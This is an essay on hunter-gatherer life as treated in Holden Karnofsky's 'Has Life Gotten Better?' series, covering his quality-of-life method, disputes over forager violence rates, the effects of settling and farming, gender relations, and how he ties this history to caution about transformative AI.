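# Hunter-gatherer life in Holden Karnofsky's "Has Life Gotten Better?" series

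## Karnofsky's question, his method and the three rival answers

Holden Karnofsky published the series "Has Life Gotten Better?" on his blog, Cold Takes, in late 2021. In it, he examines the average person's quality of life over all of human history, some 300,000 years, not only the two centuries since industrialisation. For most of human history, everyone was a hunter-gatherer (also called a forager), living on wild plants and animals. The answer to the title's question therefore depends heavily on how well foragers lived, which anthropologists and archaeologists still dispute.

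Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, Fortune, 2025) and works there on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about AI risk.

Karnofsky mostly agreed with the many books and websites arguing that life is getting better, but it bothered him that their charts covered so little of human history. For the opening post, *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he recorded the start date of 73 figures in Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, a well-known defence of modern progress. Six began before 1700, and only one, on the size of the world economy, began before 1300. Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, had a handful of relevant series that went back further, but two of the most informative, on child mortality and human height, were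 flat until 1700.

Pinker's book is about the period since the Enlightenment, so that is not a fault in it. But charts like these can't settle Karnofsky's question, which is whether improvement is "a very deep, robust pattern" that tends to happen as people accumulate knowledge and abilities, or an oddity of one short and possibly unstable period.

The question depends on a distinction Karnofsky had already drawn in *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*. There he separated empowerment, meaning people's options and capabilities, including science and technology, from well-being, meaning their health, safety, fulfilment and so on. He summarized all of history in a table of twelve columns, with one for all of prehistory and six for the last 200 years or so. He thinks empowerment has risen very consistently over time. Well-being need not have risen with it, and he allowed that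 more empowerment could even mean less well-being.

### A list of properties, and the evidence for it

Karnofsky avoided the simplest measure, happiness, partly because there is so little data on it for the past and partly because using it would have committed him to a contested philosophical position. Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes well because it feels good, because the person gets what they want, or because it contains certain goods, such as understanding or close relationships, whether or not the person cares about them. Karnofsky finds each theory unsatisfactory alone and prefers a mixture. So in the second post, *Has Life Gotten Better?: the post-industrial era*, he listed sixteen properties that seem to matter on almost anyone's view and asked how each had changed.

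He filled in the list from systematic data wherever he could, meaning data from someone who applied one consistent set of rules to score different periods. He mostly set aside diaries, historians' portraits of an age and intuitions about modern life, because they leave so much room for the reader's own worldview. He acknowledges a serious drawback, which is that for most eras the method can't show how happy people were.

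The table below gathers Karnofsky's verdicts from three posts. One covers the industrial era. *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* compares foragers with today's rich countries, and the final post, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, covers the millennia in between.

| Property | Last two centuries | Foragers compared with rich countries today | From farming to about 1800 |
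|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Large improvement | Judged through hunger and health | Very unclear |
| Hunger | Large improvement | Worse | Little or no improvement |
| Physical health | Large improvement | Worse | Child mortality flat; life expectancy probably rose late |
| Violence | Improvement, with caveats | Worse | Probably rose, later fell |
| Mental health | Mostly flat | Unknown | Unknown |
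| Substance abuse | Worse since 1990 | Presumably better | Probably somewhat worse |
| Discrimination | Improvement | Hard to compare; gender relations look bad | Probably worse, then better in Europe after 1700 |
| Treatment of children | Some signs of improvement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Use of time | Some signs of improvement | Unknown or disputed | Unknown |
| Self-assessed well-being | Some signs of improvement | Unknown | Unknown |
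| Education and literacy | Large improvement | Lower literacy | Improvement since the 1500s |
| Friendship and community | Slight improvement or no change | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freedom | Some signs of improvement | Unknown | Probably worse with farming |
| Romantic relationships | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Job satisfaction | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meaning and fulfilment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

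The industrial column has the strongest evidence, and nearly everything measured has improved or stayed level. Extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820, and child mortality has fallen and literacy has risen since 1800. Suicide rates have barely changed. Obesity, however, has risen since 1975, and deaths from substance use have risen since 1990.

The systematic data on life before farming are either ethnographic, from anthropologists' observations of foraging societies that survived into recent times, or archaeological, inferred from skeletons, graves, tools and art. Karnofsky gives more weight to the ethnography. His main source on foragers is the 2013 edition of Robert Kelly's *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, an ethnographic survey that tabulates comparable figures for many societies and covers little archaeology.

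He set out the reasons on a page of methods, the *"Has life gotten better?" supplement*. An anthropologist can watch people live. An archaeologist with a damaged skeleton has to decide whether the wound was deliberate and whether it killed, and then whether the people in that cemetery died in the same ways as everyone else. (A community might have buried its war dead separately.)

But ethnography has a serious weakness of its own, because it uses recent foragers as evidence about people who lived tens or hundreds of thousands of years earlier. Pinker has argued that recent foragers survive only on land nobody else wanted, and that earlier foragers often lived in richer places and in larger, more settled communities. Recent foragers may also have access to alcohol, which makes some of them more violent, and live near states, which may make them less violent. These distortions don't all run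 in one direction, so there is no simple correction. This weakness affects all of Karnofsky's conclusions about the distant past.

Karnofsky says he is not a historian, and nine of the sixteen rows in his comparison read "unknown". He defends the project partly on the grounds that he knew of no academic review of quality of life over the whole of history, so anyone who wanted an answer had to assemble one. Because he kept to systematic data, readers can check his work and look at the same sample of evidence. He also thought that publishing a summary with its gaps visible was a good way to invite corrections.

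That justifies the attempt, but it doesn't fill the rows. On those, he argues that the evidence on hunger, health and violence carries enough weight by itself. Even if foragers had plenty of leisure and very little inequality, he writes, both would appeal much less in a society where so many children died and people were poorly nourished. He also reports that when he traced cheerful claims about foragers to their sources, such as Wikipedia's account of sexual equality, he usually found little support.

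How persuasive this is depends on one's theory of a good life. The missing rows include mental health, self-assessed well-being, friendship and meaning, which are most of what matters to someone who judges a life by how it feels from day to day. It does little to answer this concern that Karnofsky cites the near-universal improvement since 1800 as a reason to doubt that alienation or loss of meaning are modern afflictions. The things people have measured for two centuries are mostly material, and one would expect industry to improve material conditions most. Karnofsky accepts at least part of this and says that new data on happiness could reverse his view of foragers.

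### Eden, steady progress, and a fall with farming

Karnofsky calls the most favourable view of forager life the "pre-agriculture Eden" hypothesis, which holds that life before farming was better than life in rich countries is now. The best argument for it comes from evolution. For nearly all of their history humans lived in small bands that moved camp regularly, and those who coped well with that life left the most descendants. Farming began to spread around 10,000 BCE, in the Neolithic Revolution. Natural selection has had little time to act since then, so people today still have bodies and minds suited to life in bands, but they live in cities, eat processed food and sit at desks. On this account, obesity, heart disease and perhaps depression are symptoms of that mismatch. Supporters add that foragers ate well, worked short hours and had no permanent leaders. If they are right, technological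 progress has been bad for the average person, and the sensible response is to distrust more of it, or even to undo some and recreate the conditions of band life.

Karnofsky has two doubts about the evolutionary step. Being adapted to an environment means being good at reproducing in it, and plenty of well-adapted wild animals are hungry, diseased and violent. He also points out that modern people live in many different ways, so a misery found in all of them looks more like "a risk of being human" than a product of modernity. He doesn't treat either doubt as decisive. Nearly all modern societies differ from foraging ones in some of the same ways, and it would be surprising if none of those differences did harm. He wanted to see whether the facts supported the hypothesis, and he concluded that on hunger, early death and violence they did not.

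People who believe in steady progress argue that knowledge accumulates, and that a society with more of it can feed and heal its members better. The earliest period, with the least knowledge, should therefore have been the worst, a time of starvation, disease and violence, and life should have improved ever since. Some estimates from skeletons support this view. They put prehistoric life expectancy near 20 years, against roughly 29 for the world in 1810, and if correct they suggest that health was improving very slowly long before industry. Researchers dispute them, and Karnofsky largely leaves them out of his assessment, but he says that more confidence in them might change his mind. So might evidence that settled, unequal societies were already common before farming, since that would make the distant past worse than he supposes. If more technological power has reliably meant better lives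 for 300,000 years, there is good reason to expect the next increase to help as well. Karnofsky says he used to lean more strongly towards that expectation.

Karnofsky himself thinks quality of life probably fell with farming, because more people came to live under rulers, some of them as slaves. He found no early gain to offset this. Child mortality and height look much the same before and after farming began, though the population grew.

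The next period, which Karnofsky calls the mystery period, runs from the rise of farming until about 1300 CE, when some European records become good enough to calculate homicide rates. Researchers have neither living societies to observe nor usable statistics for these millennia. The best-documented part is the ancient Mediterranean, where the historian Ian Morris's evidence indicates that people in the first centuries CE had bigger houses and far more manufactured goods than their predecessors. Karnofsky found no clear matching gain in height or child survival. He thinks it quite plausible that during this period "people were getting richer and more powerful, but not better-off". In his account, life improved sharply after industrialisation, and the average person is now better off than ever before, including in foraging times.

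This evidence doesn't show that technology is good or bad for welfare in general. The link between power and welfare held for the last two centuries but seems to have failed at least once before that, when people took up farming. For most of recorded history, nobody can say whether it held. The case that it failed with farming is much weaker than the case for the modern rise in welfare, and Karnofsky says he is "certainly not confident" of that failure.

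### How Karnofsky drew the chart

He summed up this view in a chart of average quality of life, and the chart has travelled further than the reasoning behind it. His first version had years along the bottom and was nearly useless, since the period before farming took up almost all of it. The second lines up everybody who has ever lived in order of time, so that the crowded recent centuries get more of the width. It begins 300,000 years ago. (An earlier version began 3 million years ago. He changed it after finding a mistake in his population figures.)

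The height of the line is mostly the logarithm of world income per head. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios count equally, so a doubling of income adds the same amount to quality of life whether people start out poor or rich. By itself this gives no fall at the Neolithic Revolution. Karnofsky believed there had been one, so he gave the period before farming a bonus. He guessed that 75% of people then lived in nomadic, egalitarian societies, and counted this as equivalent to multiplying income by four. If *y* is income per head, the recipe is roughly:

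- before farming: quality of life = log(4*y*) = log(*y*) + log(4)
- once farmers predominate: quality of life = log(*y*)

In natural logarithms, the bonus, log(4), is about 1.39. In the final post, Karnofsky puts the growth of world income per head at under 15% for all of history before 500 BCE, and log(1.15) is about 0.14. The bonus is therefore about ten times as large as all the income growth in those figures over the period in which farming arose and spread. Without the bonus Karnofsky added, the line would rise slightly through the Neolithic Revolution instead of dipping.

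Its steepness also comes from assumptions. He set the nomads' share of the population in 10,000 BCE at 75%, the midpoint of a guess that ran from 50% to 100%, and he assigned all population growth after that date to farming societies. In one data set he cites, the population is about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million by 7000 BCE. Under his assumptions, the number of nomads stays at 3 million, so their share drops from 75% to 30% in three thousand years.

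Karnofsky labelled the chart a subjective guess, called the bonus "somewhat arbitrary" in a footnote, and explained that he had wanted the forager period to stay well below the present because that is what he believes. Because the chart shows his opinion, nobody can cite it as evidence that farming made life worse, or that foragers lived worse than people do today. Support for that opinion has to come from the data on violence, hierarchy, health and other measures.

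The chart also leaves out animals, so the modern rise, the best-supported part of Karnofsky's account, applies only to humans. He calls the rise of factory farming in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries "a massive negative development" and thinks a line for the average animal would look very different from the human one. He found the total for all sentient beings too hard to judge and left it out of the summary.

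### Rowing, steering and advanced AI

Partway through the series Karnofsky stopped to explain why the long-run trend matters. Karnofsky, in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, compared the world to a ship and sorted attempts to improve it into five kinds. Rowing means getting the ship to wherever it is heading faster, by advancing science, technology and growth. Steering means working out where it ought to go, by anticipating future events such as climate change or the arrival of advanced AI and acting in advance. (The other three are keeping the ship where it is, making relations on board fairer, and overthrowing the people who run it.)

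Karnofsky's case for rowing is empirical. The best argument, in his words, is "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." More wealth and technology have improved life for the great majority over the last couple of hundred years, and he expects that to continue by default for at least the next few decades. He thinks the theory behind rowing has gaps, because the harms from wealth and technology are about as easy to list as the benefits. Someone in the year 0 would have had no strong grounds for predicting that more of either would improve lives. He also notes that many who promote rowing stand to get rich by it.

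Such an argument is only as strong as the record behind it, so the older history matters. A record of 300,000 years of improvement would cover a great variety of conditions, and one might trust the trend to continue through another upheaval. Two centuries cover a much narrower range. Karnofsky therefore says he is worried and uncertain about any "dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress", and would meet one with caution rather than excitement.

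The acceleration most on his mind is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the farming or industrial revolutions did. On his reading, the farming revolution lowered the average quality of life for a very long time, while the industrial revolution raised it. Two precedents with opposite results give no reason to assume that a change on this scale will turn out well unaided, which makes steering more attractive. They don't justify a forecast of harm either, and he makes none. He concedes that steering has a poor record, with historical Communism as the embarrassing example, and that he knows of hardly any cases in which people successfully foresaw and altered a development more than a decade or two away. He favours steering now because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to see coming than most of what earlier generations tried to predict.

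The newsletter Slow Boring drew a similar moral in *Human history in the very long run* (December 2021). The post discussed Karnofsky's chart but relied on Jared Diamond and other scholars for the claim that farming lowered living standards. Its writer had always dismissed fears about automation because they had always proved wrong, but he now conceded that they would have been right about one very large change, the adoption of farming. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people today are close to another such change.

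Karnofsky returned to the subject in August 2025 on an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, which covered AI and whether quality of life is still improving. According to an online summary, he repeated that life may have worsened with farming, and said that growth has generally been good but that artificial general intelligence could have bad consequences nobody foresees. The summary lists these points separately, so it is weak evidence that he argued from one to the other. It does, however, quote him on the danger of forecasting from what people have known, when "all they've ever known is a tiny fraction of human history."

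David Manheim's essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* makes the most direct use of this history in an argument about AI. Manheim grants that farming and industry brought great benefits in the end, but he argues that most people alive during each change were worse off, for about ten thousand years after farming began and for closer to a hundred after industrialisation. A bad phase caused by AI might be much shorter still, but he fears it could also be more severe. He offers odds of two to one that, if AI leads to a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did clear net harm at some point on the way.

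Manheim admits that he has little evidence. The two revolutions gave him the idea, so they can't also test it, and he got three further examples by asking ChatGPT a question that he admits was leading. He also recognises that technological revolutions may be the wrong comparison if AI turns out to be more like the appearance of a new and cleverer species. He says that vaccines and sanitation did good almost at once. A commenter on the essay doubted the industrial case too, arguing that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was normal long before the factories. On farming, Manheim goes further than Karnofsky's evidence allows. He writes of ten thousand years of "greatly worsened health and lifespans", but Karnofsky found child mortality and height roughly unchanged, and bases his own case for a decline on hierarchy, slavery and violence.

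## How violent hunter-gatherers were, and what settling down changed

Violence is one of the few features of prehistoric life that researchers have tried to measure, so Karnofsky's comparison relies heavily on it. Researchers use two measures that are easy to confuse. The violent death rate is the number of people per 100,000 who die by violence each year, while the violent death share is the percentage of all deaths that violence causes. Shares can mislead when people live much longer in one society than in another. If violence causes 10% of deaths in both, a far larger fraction of people die violently each year in the society where people die at 30 than in the one where they live to 100.

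### The quarrel over Pinker's sample

The best-known figures come from Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which drew heavily on the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles. Violence accounted for an average of about 15% of deaths at 21 prehistoric sites, 14% in eight recent hunter-gatherer societies, and 24.5% in tribes that also grew crops. The share was far lower in modern states, even counting the two world wars. Pinker's explanation, like Thomas Hobbes's, is that a central government reduces feuding and killing among the people under it.

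Karnofsky worked through the dispute in the Cold Takes post *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*. He was not convinced that the first states made life safer, because nearly all the states in Pinker's table of rates date from 1600 or later, thousands of years after the first ones. The exception, central Mexico in the century before the Spanish conquest, was about as violent as the societies without a state. Pinker does cite one closer comparison, a study of about 900 skeletons from the Americas before Columbus, in which 13.4% of hunter-gatherers had violent injuries but only 2.7% of city dwellers did. Karnofsky hadn't examined that study, but he noted that fewer than one person in ten lived in a city at any time before 1800.

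Anthropologists who study foragers had a different complaint. Richard Lee, known for his fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari, went through the 27 stateless societies in Pinker's table of war deaths. Twelve were farming peoples from New Guinea and nearby, and five were Californian or Plains Indians. The Californians lived in settled, unequal communities, and the Plains hunters rode horses, which nobody did before farming. Lee thought that at most five of the 27 resembled nomadic foragers, who in his view are the best guide to the deep past. (He didn't say which five.)

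Pinker was comparing states with all other societies, so Lee's count doesn't strictly refute him. It matters more for Karnofsky's question, because if nomads were less violent than settled people, and most early humans were nomads, then violence went up at some point.

Douglas Fry, another anthropologist, tried to measure how warlike nomads are. In 2013 he and his colleague Söderberg published a study of 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies. In 55% of the cases, one person killed one other person, and ten of the societies had no case with more than one killer. In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) went back to the same ethnographies and found a serious flaw in the study. When an ethnography described war but gave no death toll, Fry and Söderberg in effect counted zero deaths. Their study therefore shows no killings between groups among the Kaska of north-western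 Canada, although the source describes raiders scalping the dead and carrying off women. Glowacki adds that several of the peaceful societies, such as the Semang of Malaysia, lived beside much stronger neighbours and had good reason not to attack them.

It makes little difference to quality of life whether a killer came from another band or the victim's own. Anthropologists often class the !Kung as a people without war, yet the !Kung killed one another at a rate that few countries reach today. So nomadic life could have been dangerous even if Fry is right about war.

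R. Brian Ferguson disputed Pinker's archaeological evidence, arguing that seven of the 21 sites don't belong on the list and that the rest had unusually many killings. His own examples show how much the choice of site matters. In cemeteries along one gorge of the Danube, 6 of 263 adults had violent injuries, and perhaps two had died of them. Just downstream, at Schela Cladovei, 5 of 57 people had fatal wounds. According to the *"Has life gotten better?" supplement*, Karnofsky checked some of Ferguson's sites and found at least one that Pinker's list probably should have included. But Ferguson offers no overall total to compare with Pinker's. Karnofsky concluded that the skeletal evidence is either inconclusive or points to more violence than today, and is certainly not evidence of a peaceful past.

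### Whether nomads are the right guide

Lee's argument works only if early humans were mostly nomads. Pinker answered that surviving nomads occupy land nobody else wanted, and later work has given this some support. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that people before farming lived in many kinds of society, some large, settled and unequal. They list foragers from 34 regions who lived in one place for at least part of the year. Most lived beside water rich in fish or shellfish, the sort of place that farmers later took over.

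Two earlier studies compared the land of recent foragers and farmers and found no difference in how much plant matter it produced. Singh and Glowacki think this comparison was too weak. It left out industrial farming societies, and therefore valleys such as the Nile, the Ganges and the Yangtze. It also rated rainforest as highly productive, though much of its growth is inedible wood.

They also doubt that the !Kung were always as equal as Lee found them. A 1928 account describes hereditary leaders with considerable influence, and much of that leadership seems to have faded after herding peoples moved in during the 1920s.

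Singh and Glowacki have less evidence for the very distant past. They point to 27 African sites, between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people ate the kinds of food that can support a settled life, but this is not direct evidence of settlements. The clearest signs of inequality, such as burials with thousands of ivory beads, are less than about 35,000 years old and come mostly from Europe and the Mediterranean. They reply that few archaeologists have worked in Africa, and that many coastal sites are under water because the sea is now 120 metres higher than at the peak of the last ice age.

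They also make a good point that we should count people instead of places, because a few crowded places can hold a large share of the population. If 499 patches of land, each 100 square kilometres, are as thinly populated as the !Kung's, with 10 to 16 people per patch, they hold roughly 5,000 to 8,000 people in total. One more patch of the same size, as densely populated as that of the most crowded New Guinean foragers, would hold 2,500 people, or about a quarter to a third of everyone.

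This landscape is made up, but it is a useful check on Karnofsky's assumption, made for his chart, that 75% of people before farming were nomads. Settled societies could have been common enough to matter even if that figure is about right. Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*, a 2022 review written for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, also concluded that most people were probably nomads. They found it odd that settled people, who leave more behind than nomads, would have left so few traces over 300,000 years if they had been common.

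### Three nomadic societies and the present day

Karnofsky then tried to separate nomadic foragers from other stateless societies. Among the 30 for which Our World in Data had violent death rates, he found three that at least one scholarly source treats as nomadic foragers: the Murngin and the Tiwi of northern Australia, and the !Kung. The table compares his figures for them with figures for today.

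| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Median of all 30 societies | 420 |
| Murngin | 330 |
| Tiwi | 160 |
| !Kung | 42 |
| World today, high estimate | 35.4 |
| United States today, high estimate | 35.2 |
| World today, low estimate | 7.4 |
| United States today, low estimate | 6.2 |

The three have a median of 160 and rank 17th, 25th and 28th for violence among the 30. Karnofsky inferred from this, with low confidence, that violence rose when people settled. He was more confident that both nomads and settled peoples were more violent than people are now.

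The size of that second gap depends on which modern deaths count as violent. The low estimate covers killings between individuals, armed conflict and terrorism. The high one adds executions, poisonings, self-harm and road injuries, because Karnofsky couldn't tell whether the forager figures included other violent deaths. He thinks they cover murder and battle, so the low estimate is probably the fairer comparison. The !Kung rate is nearly six times the world's by the low estimate, but only about a fifth higher by the high one, much of which comes from road injuries.

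Recent years have also been unusually free of very large wars. In the Cold Takes post *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, Karnofsky spread the death tolls of history's worst episodes over the centuries in which they happened. For the twentieth century he got 81 deaths per 100,000 people per year, including deaths in famines that governments caused. Adding that to today's low estimate gives about 88, twice the !Kung rate and roughly half the Tiwi rate.

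The twentieth century isn't the worst on his list. The thirteenth comes to 98, nearly all from Genghis Khan's conquests, and the seventeenth to 105, about half from the fall of the Ming dynasty in China. These tolls are very uncertain (one estimate for Genghis Khan is 11 to 15 million dead, while Karnofsky's source gives 40 million). He found no clear fall in the overall violent death rate between 500 BCE and the mid-twentieth century, perhaps because bigger atrocities cancelled out the decline in murder. So the contrast with foragers is mostly limited to the last 50 years or so. Karnofsky wrote that he "wouldn't be shocked" if, with large wars included, the modern world turned out to be as violent as the nomads were.

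### How few deaths the rates rest on

All of these forager rates come from small numbers of killings in small populations. The San Ildefonso Agta of the Philippines are a good example. Their published rate is 129 per 100,000, more than twice the homicide rate of any country today, and it comes from eleven killings in 43 years. That is about 0.26 killings a year, so the population must have been about 200:

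- 11 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.256 killings per year
- 0.256 ÷ 0.00129 ≈ 198 people
- one killing more or less: 1 ÷ (43 × 198) ≈ 12 per 100,000

Outsiders committed at least two of the eleven killings, and without those two the rate is about 106. With ordinary chance variation, there might have been seven killings or fifteen, for a rate of 82 or 176. Killings were also few enough that a visitor could easily spend a year or two with the Agta and see no violence, which may be how some foragers got their reputation for gentleness.

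The figures for the three societies in Karnofsky's table also have problems. The Tiwi figure comes from a remark that at least sixteen men aged 25 to 45 died in feuds between 1893 and 1903. Nobody explains how that became 160 per 100,000 a year, though sixteen deaths in ten years would give exactly that rate in a population of 1,000. Karnofsky worried that someone had recorded the decade because it was so bloody, which could make the figure too high. But the remark also leaves out women, older men and boys, which could make it too low.

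Thomson and Halstead report that the anthropologist Lloyd Warner counted 100 war deaths among the Murngin over twenty years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the number. If the rate of 330 uses the doubled count, his original count would give a rate of 165.

The !Kung rate of 42 per 100,000 seems to come from 22 killings that Lee recorded over 35 years, which implies a population of about 1,500. But Halstead and Thomson's 2025 retelling of their findings in the magazine Works in Progress gives Lee's research population as 350 to 450, which would put the rate between 140 and 180. The killings presumably came from a wider area than the camps Lee studied, but the rate depends heavily on which population is used. Two exceptionally violent men were directly or indirectly involved in at least half of the 22 killings.

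Bowles's 2009 paper, the source of Pinker's forager figures, contains outright errors. Its highest figure, 30% of deaths among the Ache of Paraguay, refers to 46 people shot by Paraguayans, so it doesn't measure violence between foragers. Bowles's 17% for the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia also includes killings by outsiders. Hiwi killed 11 of the 153 people whose deaths before contact were recorded, or 7.2%. Karnofsky also found two smaller errors, so four of the eight rows in Bowles's table contained errors. Our World in Data has corrected the two serious ones, and the rates in Karnofsky's table don't depend on them.

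### The evidence since Karnofsky's post

Thomson and Halstead made the fullest attempt to do better, and Karnofsky commented on it. They began with 49 societies that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm considered good models for people before farming. These societies were independent, mobile and politically equal, and lived only on wild food. Eight had usable violent death rates, with a median of 124 per 100,000 and a range from 6.6 for the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 for the Murngin. The median among small-scale farmers was 595.

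Eight societies are a better sample than three but still a very small one, and the three Australian societies among them rank first, second and fourth. The Hadza figure is also doubtful because it leaves out killings by neighbouring peoples. Another study attributes 3.2% of Hadza deaths to violence, which at typical forager death rates would mean nearly 100 per 100,000 instead of 6.6.

Their second source was a collection of skeletons that the biologist Gómez and colleagues published in 2016. Thomson and Halstead re-sorted it by whether people farmed. Of the 13,732 skeletons from before farming, 265 (1.9%) showed signs of lethal violence, compared with 646 (5.2%) of the 12,477 from early farmers.

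To turn these shares into rates, they guessed that 20% of killings leave no mark on the bones and that decay hides about 30% of the rest. Correcting for both means dividing by 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), which raises the forager share to about 3.4%. About 3,000 per 100,000 recent foragers die each year, so a 3.4% share is roughly 100 killings per 100,000 (their figure is 103). The same steps give 277 for early farmers. With the lowest and highest corrections they considered plausible, the forager figure would range from about 70 to about 165. They say that much of this is guesswork.

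The gap between foragers and farmers depends heavily on how three settlements of the Basketmaker culture in the American Southwest are classified. At these sites, 123 of 199 skeletons showed lethal violence. The people there were moving from foraging to maize, and the review counts them as farmers because they ate so much of it. If they were counted as foragers instead, the shares would be 2.8% and 4.3%, a much smaller difference. The review includes only 154 skeletons older than 14,000 years, two of which showed lethal violence.

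For comparison, Thomson and Halstead put the twentieth century at roughly 75 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year and the years 2000 to 2019 at about 8. This supports Karnofsky's claim that people now are much safer from violence than foragers were, if "now" means this century. The foragers' rate is only about 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the whole twentieth century, and modern surgery saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, so Thomson and Halstead think it unclear which period had more violent behaviour. But surgery makes people less likely to die by violence, so it belongs in a comparison of that risk.

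None of these counts includes infanticide, which could raise the forager figures a great deal. One researcher put it at 1.2% of births for the !Kung. If births roughly balance deaths, there are about 3,000 births a year per 100,000 people, so infanticide would add about 36 deaths to a rate of 42. Other societies, including early farmers, also practised infanticide, and nobody has comparable numbers for all of them.

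Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, praised the review and acknowledged that it lowers his estimates, but said it confirms his key conclusions. He is right about the ordering, since all four of the review's figures for people without states (124, 103, 595 and 277) exceed the twentieth century's 75. He also sees the figures as support for Hobbes, but they don't test Hobbes's claim directly because the review, like Pinker's book, has no rates for early states. The lower estimates also matter, because Works in Progress's round figure of 100 for foragers is about a quarter of what Pinker's 14% share implies.

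### What changed when people settled

There are good reasons to expect settled people to fight more than nomads. Nomads who quarrel can walk away, and they own little worth stealing. Farmers and settled foragers have houses and stored food to defend, and they may go hungry if they flee. Halstead and Thomson add that chiefs can send others to fight and keep much of the gain. In their sample of early farmers, at least 41% of violent deaths come from massacre sites, compared with about 4% in the forager sample.

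Karnofsky guesses that violent death rates roughly doubled. The medians of 160 and 420 suggest a somewhat larger rise, while the violent death shares he found, 7.2% for confirmed nomads and about 15% for the full set, suggest almost exactly a doubling. The newer review's figures, 124 and 595, suggest a much larger rise.

But most of this evidence compares foragers with farmers, and Karnofsky's claim is about settling down. Halstead and Thomson know of no settled or hierarchical foragers with proper data on rates of violence. Two cases fit his claim poorly. In Halstead and Thomson's skeletal data, the Jomon of ancient Japan, who were unusually settled for foragers, had signs of lethal violence on only 0.9% of their remains. Glowacki reports that a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley found more violent injuries in the sparse populations at the end of the ice age than in the denser ones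 that followed, though he accepts that war generally increased once societies became stratified. It therefore seems likely that violence rose with farming, but it is much less certain that settling down was enough to cause the rise.

The rise in the average also depends on how many people had already settled. If settled life doubles the risk, and a quarter of people were already settled before farming, then moving everyone into villages raises the overall rate by 60%. Karnofsky thinks the rate fell back to about the nomads' level sometime before European courts began keeping usable records, around 1300. The homicide rates in the earliest of those records are 25 to 55 per 100,000 people a year, not counting deaths in battle.

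The spread of formal hierarchy is easier to establish. Robert Kelly's survey of foragers describes nomads' leaders as temporary. Shoshone "rabbit bosses", for example, directed a hunt but had no authority outside it. Nomads worked to keep things that way by mocking boastful hunters and sometimes killing bullies. Boehm found reports of such executions in over 40% of his 49 societies, so some of the violence in the forager figures helped to keep men equal. In settled societies, one person could hold lasting power over the rest, and Karnofsky guesses that this was true of nearly all farming societies before modern times.

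Some societies became settled and unequal without farming. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and shellfish, and in the 1500s they had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. On the north-west coast of North America, foragers in permanent villages kept slaves from about 1500 BCE. Every mention Karnofsky found of slavery among foragers concerned settled, unequal societies like these. He believes that nearly all early states had slaves as well, but he found the estimates of how many people were enslaved at different times too rough to show a trend.

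## Relations between men and women

A nomadic band can count as egalitarian because it has no permanent leaders, regardless of how its men treat its women. The men who kept boasters and bullies in check may have been protecting equality only among themselves. Women are about half of any population, so their treatment matters a great deal for how well the average forager lived.

### The case for equality

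The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock held that women in foraging bands had the same standing as men, although they did different work. In a passage that fellow anthropologist Paola Tabet quotes, she describes them as "female persons, with their own rights, duties" and responsibilities, rather than as men's literal equals.

In *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*, Karnofsky quotes a longer argument by Leacock. Men in hunter-gatherer bands had rituals for hunting and raiding, but there were also rituals for women's fertility, and Leacock saw no reason to assume that people valued the men's more highly. She thought the two sets of rituals expressed how much each sex needed the other. She argued that men came to use the same division to claim superiority only later, as societies developed ranks and then classes.

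Karen Endicott, who did fieldwork with the Batek of Malaysia, made a similar case in a survey chapter. She reports that Batek men and women decide for themselves where to go, what to do and whom to have relationships with, and that neither sex has an economic, religious or social advantage. She cites Richard Lee's description of the !Kung as "fiercely egalitarian". She writes that foragers in general tend to let each sex make the decisions about its own work. Public behavior can also mislead observers, since Chipewyan wives in northern Canada defer to their husbands in company but not in private.

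Part of the argument is that a woman who can feed herself depends less on her husband. Men who hunt large animals often come home with nothing, while the plants and small game that women bring in are more dependable, as Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (2024). If people move camp often, a woman can also go and live with relatives when her husband treats her badly. Among the Mbuti of Central Africa, relatives step in or the couple divorces if a husband becomes too violent, according to Endicott's chapter.

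Karnofsky thinks Leacock applies a double standard, because she treats a strict division between the sexes as harmless in a band but oppressive in a class society. He has a point, since a woman who wants to hunt but isn't allowed to has lost some freedom, even if men have lost an equivalent freedom elsewhere. But his objection doesn't affect the claim about leaving, because a wife who can leave her husband has real power over him, regardless of the band's rituals.

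### Thirty-three societies

Karnofsky trusts specific observations more than general verdicts like Lee's. He took most of his from *Ecological determinants of women's status among hunter/gatherers* (1986), in which Hayden, Deal, Cannon and Casey scored 33 foraging societies on 13 properties. In 25 of the 33, women seem to have had no possibility of becoming leaders. In 19, they had little or no voice in the affairs of the band. Only six societies escape both restrictions, so 27 have at least one and 17 have both (25 + 19 − 27). Most of the six have some other mark against them:

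| Society | Signs of inequality in the 1986 table |
|---|---|
| Dogrib | Taboos on women hunting; belief that women are inferior |
| !Kung | Taboos on women hunting |
| Tasaday | Taboos on women hunting |
| Yokuts | Exclusion of women from rituals |
| Mara | "Limited" control of children, which is hard to interpret |
| Agta | None |

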